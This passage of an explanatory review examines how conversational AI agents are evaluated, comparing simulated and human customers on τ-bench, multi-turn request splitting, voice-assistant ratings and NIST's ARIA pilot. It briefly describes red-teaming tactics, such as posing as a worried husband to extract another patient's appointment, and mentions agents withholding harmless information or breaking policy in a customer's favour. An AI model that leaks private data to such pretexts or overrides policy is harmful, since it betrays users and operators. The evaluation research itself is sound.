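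- ask for another time this week
- say that she works until 15:00
- ask for the new day and time
- say goodbye

At each turn the program takes one or more items from the top of the stack, and the agent's reply can add new ones. If the agent asks for her date of birth, a rule puts the answer on top. If the agent offers Wednesday at 11:00, another rule adds a refusal and her working hours.

A developer can trace everything such a program does back to a rule. But someone has to write the rules for each new service, and the program can't respond sensibly to a question that nobody foresaw, such as what Nadia is dreading about the check-up. Using a language model avoids the work of writing rules, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

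### The same 165 tasks with 451 people

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran all of the original τ-bench with people as the customers. They recruited 451 adults in the US through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Three separate groups each did the same 165 airline and shop tasks, for a total of 495 conversations with an agent built on GPT-5.2. Participants saw the card beside the chat window, typed "/stop" when they thought they had finished, and filled in a survey. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

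The models wrote very differently from the people. These are some of the figures for GPT-4o:

| Share of the customer's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite word such as "please" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to another request or approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turned each of these comparisons into a score from 0 to 100, where *M* is the model's figure and *H* is the human one:

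$$\text{similarity} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

GPT-4o gets 2 × 15.3 / (15.3 + 49.0), or about 48 out of 100, for politeness and about 7 for short messages. The team averaged such scores into four behaviour scores, for communication style, the amount of information per message, clarification, and reactions to errors. A fifth score reflects how close the agent's success rate with the simulator is to its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. A sixth reflects how closely the simulator's survey answers match people's. The User-Sim Index is the average of all six.

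DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index of the 31 models, at 76.0. Groups of people compared with one another scored 92.7. The models did worst on communication style, where none scored above 60.8 and people scored 87.4.

Newer and more capable models weren't better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly found that GPT-5 and a very large Qwen3.5 model were little better at passing for particular real users than a small Qwen3 model with no special training.

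Because the index works with ratios, it counts a rare behaviour as much as a common one. On 50 of the tasks, people asked the agent to clarify something in 0.8 percent of their messages and GPT-5-mini never did, which gives a similarity of 0 even though the rates differ by less than one percentage point. The index also compares averages, so a model that played the same averagely polite customer 165 times would score well on politeness, although real customers range from curt to effusive.

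Other measures of realism rank the simulators differently. Hathidara and colleagues had a language model judge how human six simulators sounded, and Claude Sonnet 4 came out near the top, ahead of GPT-4o and GPT-5. On Zhou's index it trails both by about ten points. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the judge in Hathidara's main comparison, and may have favoured its own style. When the team kept GPT-4o as the simulator and changed only the judge, its score on one measure ranged from about 0.45 to 0.81, so calling a simulator "the most realistic" means little without naming the judge.

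### An easier customer

The agent completed 63.6 percent of the tasks when people played the customers. It did better when most of the general-purpose models played them, completing up to 77.8 percent. Zhou and colleagues describe the simulators as an "easy mode" because they volunteer information, stay polite after mistakes and rarely show real frustration.

In one example from Zhou's team, a customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and postcode. The person playing the customer types "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the agent runs into an authentication error and asks again. When GPT-4o plays the customer, it gives the same two facts in a polite sentence, and the agent finds the order immediately. The person needed eight turns and GPT-4o three. Zhou's team presents this as a difference in how much customers reveal, but the person supplied exactly what the agent had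 asked for. The agent may have handled the terse message worse, or it may have made a mistake that it wouldn't repeat in another run.

An airline example supports them better. The agent pulls up the wrong reservation, and the person playing the user replies "Wrong reservation" twice. When GPT-4o plays the user in the same task, it apologises, asks for help finding the right booking and tells the agent to add three bags to the wrong one in the meantime.

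The 63.6 percent probably overstates the agent's performance too. GPT-5 screened the human conversations, and the team kept only those where it judged that the participant had played the role and answered the survey properly. The remaining participants were relatively conscientious, and the gap between people and simulators might have been wider without the screening. One of the researchers checked 51 of GPT-5's verdicts and found that it had rejected six of the 40 good conversations and accepted two of the 11 bad ones.

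Four of the 31 models were trained specifically to play users or sound human, and the agent succeeded less often with them than with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap (2026)*, a survey, describes work in which user models trained on real chats also lowered assistants' scores, and treats this as exposing weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. Zhou and colleagues say their four models were bad at following a complicated card, so a lower success rate doesn't prove that the simulated customer is more realistic.

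A simulated customer that sounds human may still give an inaccurate success rate. DeepSeek-V3.1 led the index, but across the difficulty levels, the agent's success rate with it differed from the rate with people by 11.9 points on average. The difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored only 60.3 on the index, was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people. An evaluator who mainly wants to predict success rates should choose a simulator by this difference rather than by the overall index.

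Better instructions may not make a simulated user more realistic. Zhou's team told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express some uncertainty and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44 to 28 percent, closer to the 11 percent for people. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7 to 13 percent, further from the 6 percent for people, and the overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6. This test covered one prompt on one model, so a better prompt may exist, but the evaluator would have to check it against people.

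### When the checker and the customer disagree

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers disagreed with τ-bench's automatic reward on roughly 230 of the 495 conversations. Participants judged 70.6 percent of the failed conversations successful and 33 percent of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Conversations that passed the automatic check were therefore no more likely to satisfy participants than those that failed it.

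Zhou and colleagues conclude that the reward fails to capture what users care about. That is true of the quality ratings, which were almost the same for passed and failed conversations on all eight questions, including efficiency and how human the agent seemed. For task success, there are several reasons why the participants could be the ones who were wrong, or why both could be right:

- The customer may not notice a mistake. The interface showed traces of the agent's function calls, but someone who is paid to play a role has little reason to study them.
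- The agent may have broken the policy in the customer's favour. A passenger who gets a forbidden change to a basic economy ticket will be pleased, and the reward will be 0.
- The agent may have refused correctly. The survey had a separate answer for a task that failed because of a policy the agent had clearly explained, and 81 percent of the conversations with that answer passed the check. Some of the 33 percent may be refusals of this kind.
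- The answer key may be faulty, because the study used the original tasks from before the repairs.

Nobody has sorted the disagreements into these groups, so the 70.6 percent can't yet be treated as an error rate for either the checker or the customers. A shop would want to know about both kinds of failure, because an agent that grants refunds it shouldn't needs different fixes from one that annoys people by correctly refusing refunds.

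A simulated customer can't replace the survey. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations and scored the agent 1.11 points higher than the participants did on a three-point question about whether the agent felt human-like. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for task success.

### Eighteen tasks in four countries

Seshadri and colleagues tested whether simulators represent some people better than others. They chose 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks and recruited participants in the US, India, Kenya and Nigeria, about 40 for most groups. Each participant did four tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The team replaced the customers' names with codes and removed personality descriptions so that the task card would not influence how participants talked.

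In a separate run of all 115 shop tasks, only the model playing the customer changed. The agent succeeded in 67.0 percent of tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer, 67.8 with GPT-4o, 71.3 with Kimi K2 Thinking and 75.9 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. This spread of nearly 9 points is smaller than the 15 points Jain and Sandhu later found with more simulators and more kinds of business, but still larger than many gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

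To choose tasks of varying difficulty, Seshadri and colleagues first ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. With US participants as customers, the agent completed 30.8 percent of the hardest tasks, which had failed in every simulated run. It completed 39.0 percent of the tasks with a simulated success rate of 60 percent. They conclude that simulation understates success on the hardest tasks and overstates it on moderate ones.

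Part of the first finding would have appeared even with a perfect simulator. A task with a true success rate of 20 percent fails five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33). Tasks chosen because they failed every time therefore include some that failed by chance, and a new set of runs would succeed more often. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, a task with no successes in five runs would have an expected true rate of about 14 percent.

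By that estimate, luck in the selection explains about half of the gap between 0 and 30.8 percent. The rest could be a real difference. For example, GPT-4o may misread a certain card the same way every time, while some people read it correctly. But each difficulty level has only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of that remainder.

This objection does not account for the overestimate on moderate tasks. Under the same assumption, a task with three successes in five has an expected true rate of 57 percent, still far above 39.0 percent.

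Seshadri and colleagues also reran the 18 tasks after telling the simulator to be less polite. Eleven tasks changed difficulty level, which they took as a sign that the results are sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Here too, chance alone would produce much the same result. A task with a true success rate of 50 percent gets the same number of successes in two sets of five runs about a quarter of the time. A cleaner design would use one set of runs to choose the tasks and a fresh set to compare with people. Zhou's team came closer to this by defining a task's difficulty as its average success rate over all 31 simulators.

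### The dialect gap

The US participants identified themselves as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent succeeded in 50.6 percent of tasks with the first group and 39.4 percent with the second. The difference remained statistically significant after the team accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, at 52.1 percent versus 33.4 percent, although that age group included only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English.

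The agent made the right function call with a wrong value, such as the wrong item number, in 39.0 percent of the conversations with speakers of African American Vernacular English and 25.2 percent of those with speakers of Standard American English. The study can't separate the effects of race and dialect because the two coincided in the sample. It also doesn't show which words or habits caused trouble.

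Among 18- to 34-year-olds, success rates with participants from India, Kenya and Nigeria were between 43.5 and 46.2 percent. The differences between countries were too small to distinguish from chance.

A test with one simulated customer gives a single success rate, so it would not reveal these differences between groups of users. The simulated rates were off by an average of 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Small groups inflate such figures because deviations in either direction count as error. But these two groups are the larger ones in the study, so the difference between them is fairly credible.

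Giving the simulator an identity didn't reliably help. When the team gave it a typical name and home city, such as Ramesh from Mumbai, the average error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants but rose by 8.6 for Kenyan ones. The simulated customers from the three countries also showed no obvious differences in language.

### Mistakes by the simulated customer

A simulator can also fail to follow its card. Jain and Sandhu had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight requirements for the customer in each task, taken from the card and the general rules for simulated customers. The same model then checked each conversation against the requirements.

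The most common fault, with 480 cases, was giving information before the agent had asked for it. In one phone-company task, the customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." This hardly affected the agent's success rate, but it made the test easier, as the agent made about one fewer function call in successful conversations. Real callers often give their name and number straight away, so this breaks the benchmark's rules more than it departs from realism.

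Straying from the goal was rarer, with 134 cases, but far more damaging. The success rate was about 52 points lower in conversations where the customer gave up early or accepted something the card ruled out. Part of this gap may arise because customers are more likely to abandon the goal when the agent is already doing badly.

A third kind of fault can make a result meaningless. In another phone task, Gemma-26B, playing the customer, wrote that it was turning off airplane mode but never made the function call. The simulated phone stayed in airplane mode, and the agent had no way of knowing this.

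The customer committed at least one breach in 24.4 percent of the conversations that the agent passed, so a developer can't find bad simulators by looking only at failures. The true share may be higher, because Claude gave full marks to 23 of the 54 phone conversations in which a program found that the customer had skipped a required action on the phone.

*SEATauBench* (Nguyen, Adila and colleagues, 2026) separates serious customer errors into those that helped the agent and those that hindered it. Nadia's card says she doesn't know which times are free, so her player would help the agent by asking for Thursday at 16:30 before the agent had mentioned that slot. The player would hinder the agent by wrongly giving 1989 as her year of birth, or by ending the conversation before the agent had moved the appointment, and the agent would then fail a task it could not have completed.

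Nguyen's team translated τ²-bench into five languages, including Thai and Vietnamese. Qwen3-235B played the customer, and another language model looked for errors. The simulated customer made a serious error in 21.0 percent of the English conversations. When the policy, data and conversation were all in another language, the share was as high as 30.8 percent. In the English airline tasks, the most common serious error was making up facts.

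Barres and colleagues reported only 6 percent for their phone conversations, but the figures aren't comparable because they used a different simulator and review method. In the translated tests, the agents' average success rate fell from 62 percent in English to 51 percent in the fully translated version, and some of that drop must be due to the simulated customer's errors. Before comparing languages, a tester should at least rerun the conversations in which the customer made a serious error.

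### Evidence in favour of simulators

Dou and colleagues reached a much more favourable conclusion, using different kinds of tasks. They paid 107 people to talk to nine language models, either to solve a maths problem or to write a document such as an email, which produced 909 conversations. Participants picked a problem or topic that interested them and rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the user in simulated versions of the conversations, and a language model rated the assistant.

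The team grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, which gave 27 averages for each kind of task, and measured how similarly people and simulators ranked them. A score of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. A simulator given only the task scored 0.61 for maths tutoring and 0.55 for documents. Adding a profile of the individual user, with details such as message length and whether they asked for clarification, raised the scores to 0.77 and 0.70. A maths conversation cost 9 cents with a simulator and $5.33 with a person.

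However, the profiles came from the same people's real conversations with the assistants. How a person writes depends partly on how well the assistant is doing, so a profile may already reflect some of what the test is meant to measure. An evaluator who wants to avoid collecting human conversations also wouldn't have any to draw profiles from, although Dou and colleagues show that one set of profiles can be reused to test later models.

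The ratings also separate bad assistants from good ones better than they separate good ones from each other. When the team used its best simulators to rate 18 assistants on document writing, 17 scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction quality, while Phi-3 Medium, a small model from 2024, scored 5.57. People would not have agreed on a fine ranking either. When two participants wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9 percent of cases.

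In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) trained several very small models to play the customer, instead of relying on prompting. The training data was 87,677 real conversations from a telecoms company's technical support chat. The best model was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). In blind comparisons, 16 volunteers from the company chose the more authentic of two conversations. The real conversations were rated 1111 and the small model's 1103, which means a real one would be chosen in about 51 of 100 comparisons between the two. GPT-4o-mini, which had instructions but no special training, was rated 845.

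A program trained to tell real conversations from generated ones did much better, identifying the small model's conversations correctly 97.7 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Either it detects patterns that no reader would notice in a single conversation, or it relies on irrelevant details. The small model also played the support agent in these conversations, so the program may have been detecting the agent's messages rather than the customer's. When it judged single customer messages placed in real conversations, its accuracy fell to 77.9 percent.

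Veyret and colleagues didn't use their simulator to test an agent, so it isn't known whether its realism makes success rates more accurate. It may not, since sounding human didn't help Zhou's four specialised models carry out a task with conditions and fallbacks. Playing the user in a support chat about a broken television box is easier than following the average τ-bench card.

### What a simulator can be trusted for

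Simulators are most useful for finding faults and for comparing versions of the same agent. They can run every task many times overnight, and a duplicate appointment is a fault whether the user was a person or a model. Comparisons require the same simulator throughout, including the model version and the prompt. An evaluator who publishes a success rate should report both, because a different simulator can change the rate by 15 percentage points.

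A comparison of agents is safer if it holds with several simulators. *HAS-Bench (2026)* measured how much agents gain when a simulated person takes part in the task. In a check on 60 tasks, the gain varied in size with the simulator but was positive for every pairing of agent and simulator. Using several simulators doesn't protect against a bias they share, such as politeness, or against one that favours a particular agent. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents (2026)* made a simulated user give more favourable feedback to one agent. This changed the agents' scores and ranks, and none of the four existing suites tested for checking simulators detected the bias.

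Simulated users are a poor way to estimate customers' absolute success rate, their satisfaction, or differences between groups of customers. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people play the user in a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. If the agents rank in the same order in both tests, the evaluator can put more trust in the large simulated one.

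People who play customers from cards aren't real customers either. Seshadri's team read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, and judged who caused each failure. With simulated customers, the agent was responsible for 48.9 percent of the failures and the customer for 40.0 percent. With people, the agent was responsible for 24.5 percent and the customer for 62.2 percent.

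Many of the mistakes attributed to customers in these conversations are departures from the card. A participant who forgets to ask for the cheaper lamp has failed the task, even though a real customer who didn't ask for it probably wouldn't care much about it. Some of the gap between people and simulators therefore reflects how well participants play their roles, and the agent's success rate could be higher or lower with real customers than with participants.

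Participants, like the scenario callers in the Pittsburgh bus study, also have nothing at stake. Dou and colleagues reduced the problem by letting people choose their own topic, but then the evaluator has no answer key. An evaluator testing an agent that books appointments can keep the answer key by recruiting people who actually need to reschedule one and asking them beforehand which times they could accept.

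## The same models and tasks tested in different formats

To measure how format affects scores, an evaluator has to test the same models, or the same tasks, in more than one format and change as little else as possible. Published tests of open chat, goal-oriented dialogue and function calling usually also differ in their users, scenarios and scoring, so comparing their results reveals little about the effect of format.

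### One voice study, three formats

Gan and colleagues came closest to a direct comparison by randomly assigning each of their 776 participants a model and a scenario. The participants were native English speakers in the US, half of them women, recruited through Prolific. They were paid 25 cents per minute of conversation, so anyone who ended a dull conversation early earned less.

Afterwards they gave five ratings from 1 to 6: overall satisfaction, how well the assistant understood them, how natural it sounded, the quality of its answers, and how effectively it helped them reach their goal.

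Gan's team mainly wanted to know whether tests without a live user can predict these ratings. They tested the models on 40 such tasks, from transcribing speech to answering trivia questions, with about 16,000 items. Across the seven models, the average score on these tasks had a correlation of 0.85 with overall satisfaction.

With only seven models, this correlation is very uncertain. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.98, and the measured value falls to 0.72 without the weakest model, Ultravox. GPT-4o-audio-preview and Qwen3-Omni both scored 0.575 out of 1 on the static tasks, but people rated them 4.98 and 4.21. That gap is more than four times its margin of chance error, so the static tasks did not measure something that people noticed within ten minutes.

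The team then trained a statistical model to predict satisfaction from the static items and reported a correlation of 0.98 for a selection of 100 items, but that figure includes predictions for models used in the training. In a fairer test that held back two models at a time, the trained version ordered 88 percent of the pairs correctly, against 83 percent for the same items without training. With 21 pairs, that is a gain of about one pair.

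The paper gives separate ratings by format only for function calling, which made up 284 of the conversations. It has none for open chat or for goal-oriented dialogue, but subtraction recovers the average for those two formats together. GPT-4o-audio-preview averaged 4.98 over 114 conversations, a total of 568 points. Its 44 function-calling conversations averaged 4.80, or 211 points. The other 70 conversations share the remaining 357 points, which makes 5.10 each. The same calculation for all seven models gives:

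| Model | All formats | Function calling | Open chat and goal-oriented dialogue | Function-calling steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio-preview | 4.98 | 4.80 | 5.10 | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.66 | 4.43 | 4.77 | 61.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.67 | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 4.21 | 3.73 | 4.55 | 36.6% |
| Voxtral Small | 3.98 | 3.03 | 4.43 | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview | 3.69 | 3.52 | 3.80 | 55.7% |
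| Ultravox | 3.34 | 2.50 | 3.75 | 30.1% |

Participants rated every model lower for function calling, but the drop varied a lot. GPT-4o-audio-preview lost 0.3 points and Voxtral lost 1.4. Formats were randomly assigned, so differences between participants are unlikely to explain the drop. But the function-calling tasks also included a progress panel and a dollar bonus, either of which could have made participants harsher.

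The format also changed the order of the models. Voxtral led GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview by 0.63 points in the two talking formats but trailed it by 0.49 in function calling. That swing is about 2.7 times its margin of chance error, but this pair was the most striking of 21, so chance may have enlarged the swing. If the swing is real, the overall ranking of these two models depends on the mix of formats. Voxtral ranked higher in the study, but would have ranked lower if more than about 56 percent of the conversations had been function calling.

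Among dissatisfied users of GPT-4o-mini-audio-preview, 18.6 percent complained of audio glitches and 30.9 percent of a voice or language that kept changing. These problems may explain why participants weren't more satisfied with it than with Qwen3-Omni, even though it completed more function-calling steps. They rated Qwen3-Omni slightly higher for effectiveness, at 3.93 against 3.80, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants could see on the panel how many calls were missing, so they didn't simply overlook Qwen3-Omni's failures.

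Participants' satisfaction with individual conversations had a correlation of about 0.78 with effectiveness and with the quality of the answers, but only 0.63 with naturalness. Yet the most common complaint, from 266 of the 621 dissatisfied participants, was that the assistant sounded robotic or unnatural. Both findings can be true if nearly every assistant sounds stiff, because stiffness would then annoy many people without explaining why they prefer one conversation to another.

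Some of the annoyance came from the test software, which waited for two seconds of silence before it treated the participant's turn as finished, and 143 people complained about slow replies. The delay was the same for every model, so it hardly affects the ranking, but it makes the ratings lower than they would be for a product that answers faster.

### How many conversations a comparison needs

Gan's study was large enough to separate some models overall, but not within each format. How large a study has to be depends on the standard error, which measures how much a result would typically vary if the evaluator repeated the study with new participants. For the difference between two models' average ratings, it is:

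$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2}{n_A} + \frac{s_B^2}{n_B}}$$

Here *n* is the number of conversations with each model and *s* is the standard deviation of its ratings. The top two models were GPT-4o-audio-preview (*s* = 0.97, *n* = 114) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (*s* = 1.16, *n* = 110). Their mean ratings differed by 0.32 points, and the standard error of that difference is 0.14, so the gap was 2.2 standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much in about 3 of 100 such studies.

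Open chat was meant to make up a fifth of the conversations, about 22 per model. With that sample, the standard error is √5 times larger, or 0.32, so the same gap is only 1.0 standard error. Two equally good models would show a gap at least that large about a third of the time. Gan's team did not publish the open-chat ratings, but those ratings could not have shown which of the two models was better at open chat.

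An evaluator needs about 180 conversations per model in each format to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of 0.32 points at the usual threshold of two standard errors. For seven models in three formats, that makes 3,780 conversations, nearly five times as many as Gan's team collected. At the study's rates, paying the participants alone would cost between $10,000 and $15,000. Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many conversations.

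A larger study can still be unfair if participants choose their model, because people who already like ChatGPT might choose OpenAI's models and rate them generously. Random assignment prevents this on average, but the groups in a single study can still differ. In Gan's study, function calling made up 41 percent of the conversations with Qwen3-Omni but only 32 percent of those with Voxtral. Function calling got the lowest ratings, so this difference favored Voxtral. With the planned 40 percent share for both, Voxtral's average would fall from 3.98 to 3.87, and Qwen3-Omni's lead would grow from 0.23 to 0.35 points.

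An evaluator can avoid the problem by fixing in advance how many participants will test each combination of model and format. A program lists the same number of places for every combination, shuffles the list and gives each new participant the next place. If people drop out, the program can put their places back on the list.

The same method works for individual scenarios. Gan's study had 40 function-calling scenarios and 284 conversations, so each scenario came up about seven times, or about once per model. If every model is tested on each scenario equally often, a hard scenario lowers every model's average and the comparison stays fair. The study's goal-oriented cards came up too rarely for differences in difficulty to balance out across models.

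Repeating scenarios has a cost, because people who play the same scenario tend to have similar experiences. If *m* people play each scenario with a given model, *n* conversations contain only as much information about that model's average as this many unrelated ones:

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the scenario. Suppose ρ is 10 percent and 180 conversations use ten scenarios, with 18 people playing each one. The formula gives 180 / 2.7, so the conversations are worth about 67 independent ones. With 60 scenarios and three people each, they are worth 150. The loss is smaller when the evaluator only compares models on the same scenarios, because the shared difficulty cancels out. But ten scenarios can still favour one model by accident, and adding participants won't fix that. Where the budget allows, it is usually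 better to write more scenarios than to repeat a few many times.

### The same request, whole and in pieces

Laban and colleagues kept the task constant and changed only how the user delivered it. Their average drop of 39 percent (33 percent in the 2026 repetition with newer models) covers six kinds of task. One of these comes from BFCL. The model gets a set of function descriptions and a request, and has to write the matching calls. Five of the 15 models scored as follows (in percent):

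| Model | Whole request | Pieces in one list | Pieces over several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 98.5 | 98.4 | 72.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| GPT-4o | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.4 | 96.0 | 33.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |

When the whole request comes in one message, the five models score within four points of one another, so a developer would have no reason to prefer any of them. When the request arrives in pieces, Command A completes about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each figure averages ten runs on roughly 100 requests, so gaps of that size can't be due to chance. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and their successors may rank differently, but a test that uses only whole requests would not reveal the change in ranking.

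The middle column shows that rewording isn't to blame in function calling either.

Laban's team also varied the number of pieces, cutting each of 31 requests into anything from two to eight and running them with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Two pieces were enough to make the results much less reliable, and cutting the requests more finely made little further difference. An evaluator can therefore start testing an agent for this weakness with a scenario in which the user adds a single detail in the second message.

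Splitting a task across several messages does not always lower scores. When the user sent a German document two sentences at a time for translation into English, both models scored about as well as with the whole document. Each new pair of sentences only adds to the translation, while a new condition in a booking request can change the entire answer. Goal-oriented dialogue and function calling usually involve such conditions.

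The drop is hard to remove by changing the set-up. When the simulated user repeated all earlier pieces with each new one, GPT-4o's average on four of the tasks rose from 59.1 to 65.3 percent, still below the 93.0 percent it reached with whole requests. Lowering the temperature, which makes the model's choice of words less random, didn't help much either. At the lowest setting, GPT-4o's results on a whole request hardly varied between runs. When the pieces were spread over a conversation, its good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points, because one different word early on can change the rest of the conversation.

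Laban and colleagues believe that their figures understate the problem in real use, since their simulated user always supplies every piece by the end and never gives up in frustration. Their scoring was also lenient, because the model could offer an answer after every message and the conversation ended as soon as one was right. However, real users can put the model back on track by objecting to a wrong guess, so real conversations may go better or worse than the simulated ones.

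The design is easy to copy for a booking agent. In the first version, Nadia Brandt writes in one message that she works until 15:00 all week, can't make her Tuesday check-up and wants another time this week outside her working hours. In the second version, the same facts appear as a list. In the third, she first asks for another time and mentions her working hours only in a later message. The correct answer in all three is Thursday at 16:30. If the agent passes the first two but fails the third, its developer learns that it can use the facts when they come together but loses track of them over several messages.

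### The same medical cases, with and without a person

Bean and colleagues tested models in three formats on the same ten medical scenarios. In the first, the models received the full description and answered questions about it. In the second, a language model played the patient, and in the third, members of the public did. Neither the models' own answers nor the conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly members of the public would do.

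Working alone, the models in the study nearly always named a relevant condition. That rate fell by about 25 percentage points when people described the problem and the models answered, and by at least another 30 points between the models' replies and people's final answers.

A simulated patient can reproduce the first loss to some extent if its card tells it to leave out details. The second is much harder to simulate because a person may skim a long reply, distrust it or choose the wrong one of three suggestions, while a language model playing the patient processes every word. An evaluator can measure the second loss only by asking participants afterwards what they believe and what they would do. Litman and Pan did this with TOOT by having callers write down the train times.

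Unlike the other comparisons, Bean's study had a control group without a language model. Gan's ratings show which assistant people preferred, but not whether people would have planned a week of meals just as well with a search engine. For an agent that replaces an existing service, such as a receptionist or a web form, a control group that uses the old service may be more informative than a group that uses a second agent.

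### The same scenarios under script, attack and ordinary use

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that used three kinds of testing for each scenario. Five organisations submitted seven applications. The scenarios were a TV guide that must not reveal spoilers, a meal planner that must respect the user's diet and preferences, and a travel planner that must not invent facts.

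In **model testing**, the application received a fixed list of messages. The meal planner's script starts with hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. Later messages ask for a vegetarian version, a budget under $50, a version that accounts for a nut allergy, meat that is as raw as possible, and a version for someone with coeliac disease. The last message asks whether the ingredients shouldn't include cheese.

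In **red teaming**, people tried to make the application fail. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled for this part in September and October 2024. Any adult living in the US could join. The participants attacked three language models. For the travel scenario, the instructions suggested getting the planner to describe a drive from San Diego to Honolulu.

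In **field testing**, people used the application as they might at home. They were asked to plan a meal around their own diet or a trip they might want to take, and to continue until they had what they needed. NIST uses this kind of testing to learn what content people encounter, and how often and for whom it does good or harm. Participants have a more personal goal than they would with a card about an invented customer, but the evaluator has no answer key.

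Seven annotators labelled 508 of the dialogues, and the people who took part in red teaming and field testing also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the answers into scores from 0 to 10, where a higher score means more risk. NIST (2025) published three examples:

| | Travel planner (application A) | TV guide (application B) | Meal planner (application C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
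| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns, because each covers a different application and task. The kind of testing that found the most risk also differs from column to column. The script found almost nothing wrong with the travel planner, but it gave the meal planner a worse score than people who were trying to break it did. The TV guide did worst with ordinary users. A company that relied on the script alone would have approved the travel planner and rejected the meal planner, while field testing would have put the two close together.

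The meal planner's script may have been harder than anything people asked. It combines many restrictions, some of them conflicting, while a person planning dinner usually has one or two. The script is also fixed, so a message such as "Actually, this is what I meant" arrives regardless of the planner's last reply, as in BFCL's scripted conversations.

The TV guide's results show why it helps to have both annotators and users. NIST's definition of failure covers withholding harmless information as well as revealing spoilers. Field testers gave the guide the lowest possible risk score, 0.0, for revealing spoilers, but only 5.0, halfway up the scale, for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction. That pattern fits an application that withholds too much. But users asking about an unfamiliar series can't always recognise a spoiler, so the guide may have revealed some despite the 0.0.

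The overall scores depend heavily on how NIST combined the results. It used a measurement tree, which *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) defines as a structure in which each value summarises the values below it by a method the evaluator chooses. One example in the paper starts with two pairs of data points, 1 and 3, and 2 and 2. Averaging each pair and then averaging the results gives 2, while taking the maximum at both steps gives 3.

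In all three published examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three scores below it. The meal planner's 6.30 therefore comes entirely from a script of eight messages, not from red teaming or field testing. The average of its three scores is 4.16. Taking the highest score makes sense if the reader wants to know the worst result found in testing, but the overall score can then depend on the least representative test.

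The scores have no margins of error, and NIST planned the pilot with far fewer test runs and people than a full evaluation. Greenberg and colleagues say that, for now, measurement trees are better for describing a system than for comparing systems. The annotations are uncertain too. Annotators judged whether a dialogue violated the rules, answering yes 185 times and no 445 times, and 111 times they couldn't tell. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they answered yes 49 times and no 218 times. Yes answers make up 29 percent of the clear answers in the first set and 18 percent in the second, although the two sets may not cover the same dialogues. NIST followed the pilot with a planning manual for evaluations of this kind, dated September 2026.

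The pilot's comparison is also less controlled than it looks, because the three kinds of testing covered the same subject but used different tasks. The script included a question about burgers for a coeliac, the attackers asked whatever seemed likely to work, and ordinary users asked about their own dinners. A tighter version would test the same rule in all three. At Nadia's dental practice, the rule could be that the agent never tells anyone about another patient's appointment. The script would include a direct request for those details, a red teamer would pose as a worried husband, and annotators would look for leaks in ordinary bookings. If the agent then did worse in one kind of testing, the evaluator would at least know that the rule had stayed the same.
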